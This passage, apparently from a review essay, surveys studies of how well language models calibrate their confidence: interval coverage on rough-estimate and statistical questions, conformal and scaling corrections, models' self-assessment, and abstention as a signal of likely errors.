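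Like *SciPredict*, BrainBench tests prediction, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts. They also checked models with known training data and found that scientific articles inside and outside that data looked similar on their measure of memorization, whereas the Gettysburg Address stood out. They suspect that models absorb an article that appears only once as part of a general pattern. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) later found that models trained on backward text also did very well on BrainBench. Success may therefore depend on statistical patterns in abstracts that have little to do with how a neuroscientist would reason.

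### Ranges around numerical estimates

A model can also express confidence in a figure by giving a range. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested this with FermiEval, a set of rough-estimate questions such as how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. The answers are powers of ten, so the model might give a range from 10¹⁰ to 10¹².

One study asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model (the paper names two different versions) for intervals at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% confidence. On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for higher confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

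Some of the misses may be errors in the answer key. One question asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the listed answer is 10¹³. The state has an area of about 1.2 × 10¹¹ square metres, and a penny laid in a grid takes up about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ square metres:

(1.2 × 10¹¹) / (3.6 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴

If the answer key were wrong, a model that gave a narrow range around the correct number would be marked wrong. But errors in the answer key can't explain why coverage stayed the same when the models were supposed to be more certain.

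Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it were looking at its own beliefs through a tunnel. In this account, the model has a full distribution of plausible answers, but each time it replies, it uses only a random slice of that distribution. If the distribution is accurate, then

coverage = stated level × share of the distribution in the slice

With a slice of 65%, an interval stated at 90% would contain the true value about 59% of the time, and one stated at 99% about 64% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's results were roughly in line with this. But they would look much the same if the model gave similar intervals whatever level the prompt requested.

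There is better evidence that GPT-4o-mini's stated intervals left out uncertainty that was in its probabilities. When Epstein and colleagues built new intervals from the probability the model gave to each power of ten, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels, but was still too low.

Hobor and colleagues tested newer models and also found severe overconfidence. Their questions were about population statistics that could be calculated from public datasets but did not appear word for word in published sources, so this was not a pure test of recall either. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% intervals contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made the intervals wider on average but didn't reliably improve coverage.

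Models are overconfident even when they can search for information or analyse data. *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked models to forecast numbers after searching for relevant material. *CausalDS* (2026) tested how well AI agents estimate causal effects from data and found that every model did worst on intervals.

| Task | Model | Stated level | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimates | GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 59% |
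| Population statistics | Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 43% |
| Forecasts, with search | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79% |
| Forecasts, with search | GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75% |
| Causal effects, with data | GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 46% |

The table can't be used to rank the models because the questions differ too much. The forecasting results are the most encouraging, and newer models generally had better coverage than their predecessors on that test. GPT-6 Astra's 46% is imprecise because it comes from few tasks, but it is far enough below 95% to show that a more capable model can still give intervals that are much too narrow.

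### Widening the ranges

Epstein and colleagues corrected the intervals with a method called conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to work out how much wider the intervals should be:

1. Ask the model for intervals on a set of questions with known answers.
2. For each question, measure how far the answer lies outside the interval. If it lies inside, the distance is negative.
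3. Put the distances in order from smallest to largest and choose one far enough up the list. For 95% coverage with 500 known answers, this is the 476th.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by that distance.

If the chosen distance were three powers of ten, a range of 10¹¹ to 10¹² would become 10⁸ to 10¹⁵. After the correction, all three models had close to the right coverage. But every interval grows by the same amount, so the correction doesn't show which estimates are better.

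Hobor and colleagues scaled the intervals instead. Suppose a model estimates that 20% of people in a country smoke and gives a range of 18% to 22%, which is four points wide. If the known answers show that errors can reach three times the width, the new range extends 12 points either side, from 8% to 32%. Wider ranges grow more, so this version preserves any information in their widths.

Scaling brought coverage close to 95% in most cases, but one bad miss can make every range much wider. This is because each adjustment used at most about 30 known answers, and with so few, the rule for 95% coverage is based on the largest error. Scaling also keeps each range centered on the model's estimate, even when that estimate is biased. For percentages from a US health survey, the models' median answer was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

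Conformal prediction works only if the known answers resemble the unknown ones. Someone who wants effect sizes from 200 psychology papers could look up 50 at random and use the model's errors on those to adjust its ranges for the other 150. If they used unemployment rates for the adjustment instead, which models recall almost perfectly, the ranges would be far too narrow. The adjusted ranges could also be so wide that they include almost every plausible value, but the user would then at least know not to rely on the model.

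### Does the model know what it knows?

Moran and Whiting asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer particular questions, then tested them on those questions. For one of the six question sets, which came from a reading test, they removed the passages that contained the answers, so the models had to rely on memory.

On these factual questions, the models mostly agreed about which were hard. They differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer, and Google's Gemini models were the most overconfident. When one model said it could answer a question and another said it couldn't, the first was hardly more likely to do better, after allowing for differences in their overall accuracy. Moran and Whiting conclude that what a model says about its own abilities fits another model's results about as well as it fits its own.

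If the same is true of research results, a confidence rating would mostly reflect how well known a study seems. The rating would help users tell a figure for US inflation from one in an obscure psychology experiment, but they can often do that themselves. If the model had memorized the figures from 50 of 100 moderately well-known studies, more or less by chance, the rating would not help users identify those 50.

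The relationship between confidence and accuracy largely disappeared when Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which all the models agreed. This is a demanding test, because confidence is most useful on very easy and very hard questions. They also let the models express confidence only as a yes or no, whether they asked before or after the model attempted an answer. A rating from 1 to 10 might be more informative.

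*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) gives some evidence that stated confidence tracks accuracy. It divided each model's answers into the 30% with the lowest confidence, the middle 40% and the 30% with the highest. In most models, accuracy generally rose from one group to the next, whether the model rated its confidence before or after solving the problem. However, a difference between large groups of answers doesn't make the rating of any single answer reliable.

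Training may make confidence ratings more useful. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that leading models' accuracy on hard mathematics problems was almost unrelated to their stated confidence. After special training, smaller Qwen3 models were more often right when they were more confident. The leading models still scored better on standard measures of calibration, but only because they got more problems right. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, also concludes that leading models largely fail to express their uncertainty faithfully, and that training can help.

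### Abstention as a signal

Whether a model chooses to answer can also help identify its errors. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had models answer questions, then gave them the chance to abstain. In all 16 combinations of model and question set, the models abstained more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right.

One question set, SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions. Gemini 3 Flash got 91.1% of 1,000 questions right, apparently in a multiple-choice format. It later abstained on 29.2% of the questions it had got wrong and 7.6% of those it had got right. The table shows these rates as numbers of questions.

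| | Right at first | Wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 911 | 89 |
| Abstained later | 69 | 26 |
| Did not abstain | 842 | 63 |

Leaving out the questions on which the model abstained would raise its accuracy only from 91.1% to 93.0%, and would discard 69 correct answers to remove 26 wrong ones.

At these abstention rates, the model's answers would be even less reliable for figures it rarely recalls. Suppose it would get 10 of 100 effect sizes right. If it abstained on 7.6% of the right ones and 29.2% of the wrong ones, about 9 right answers and 64 wrong ones would remain, so about 13% of the figures it gave would be correct. For most of them to be correct, it would have to abstain on about 90% of the wrong ones.

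Some models may be better at declining to answer when a question is clearly unanswerable, as Anthropic's were with made-up investment factors, but Claude Opus 4.7 still gave many wrong figures for a real series. An answer is therefore only weak evidence that the model has the right figure, while an abstention is a fairly good reason to look the figure up.

Developers can train models to abstain more selectively. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that starts with short factual questions based on documents from the model's training text. The developers used the model's attempts at these questions to find out which ones it could answer correctly, then trained it to answer those and abstain on the rest. As training progressed, the model made fewer confident errors, while its accuracy on the questions it could answer stayed about the same.

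A model can also avoid confident errors by abstaining on almost everything. The Beam report therefore gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. A recall-only test for research figures would need to do the same, because a model with 5 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 90 abstentions is 50% accurate on the questions it answers, the same as a model with 50 right and 50 wrong.
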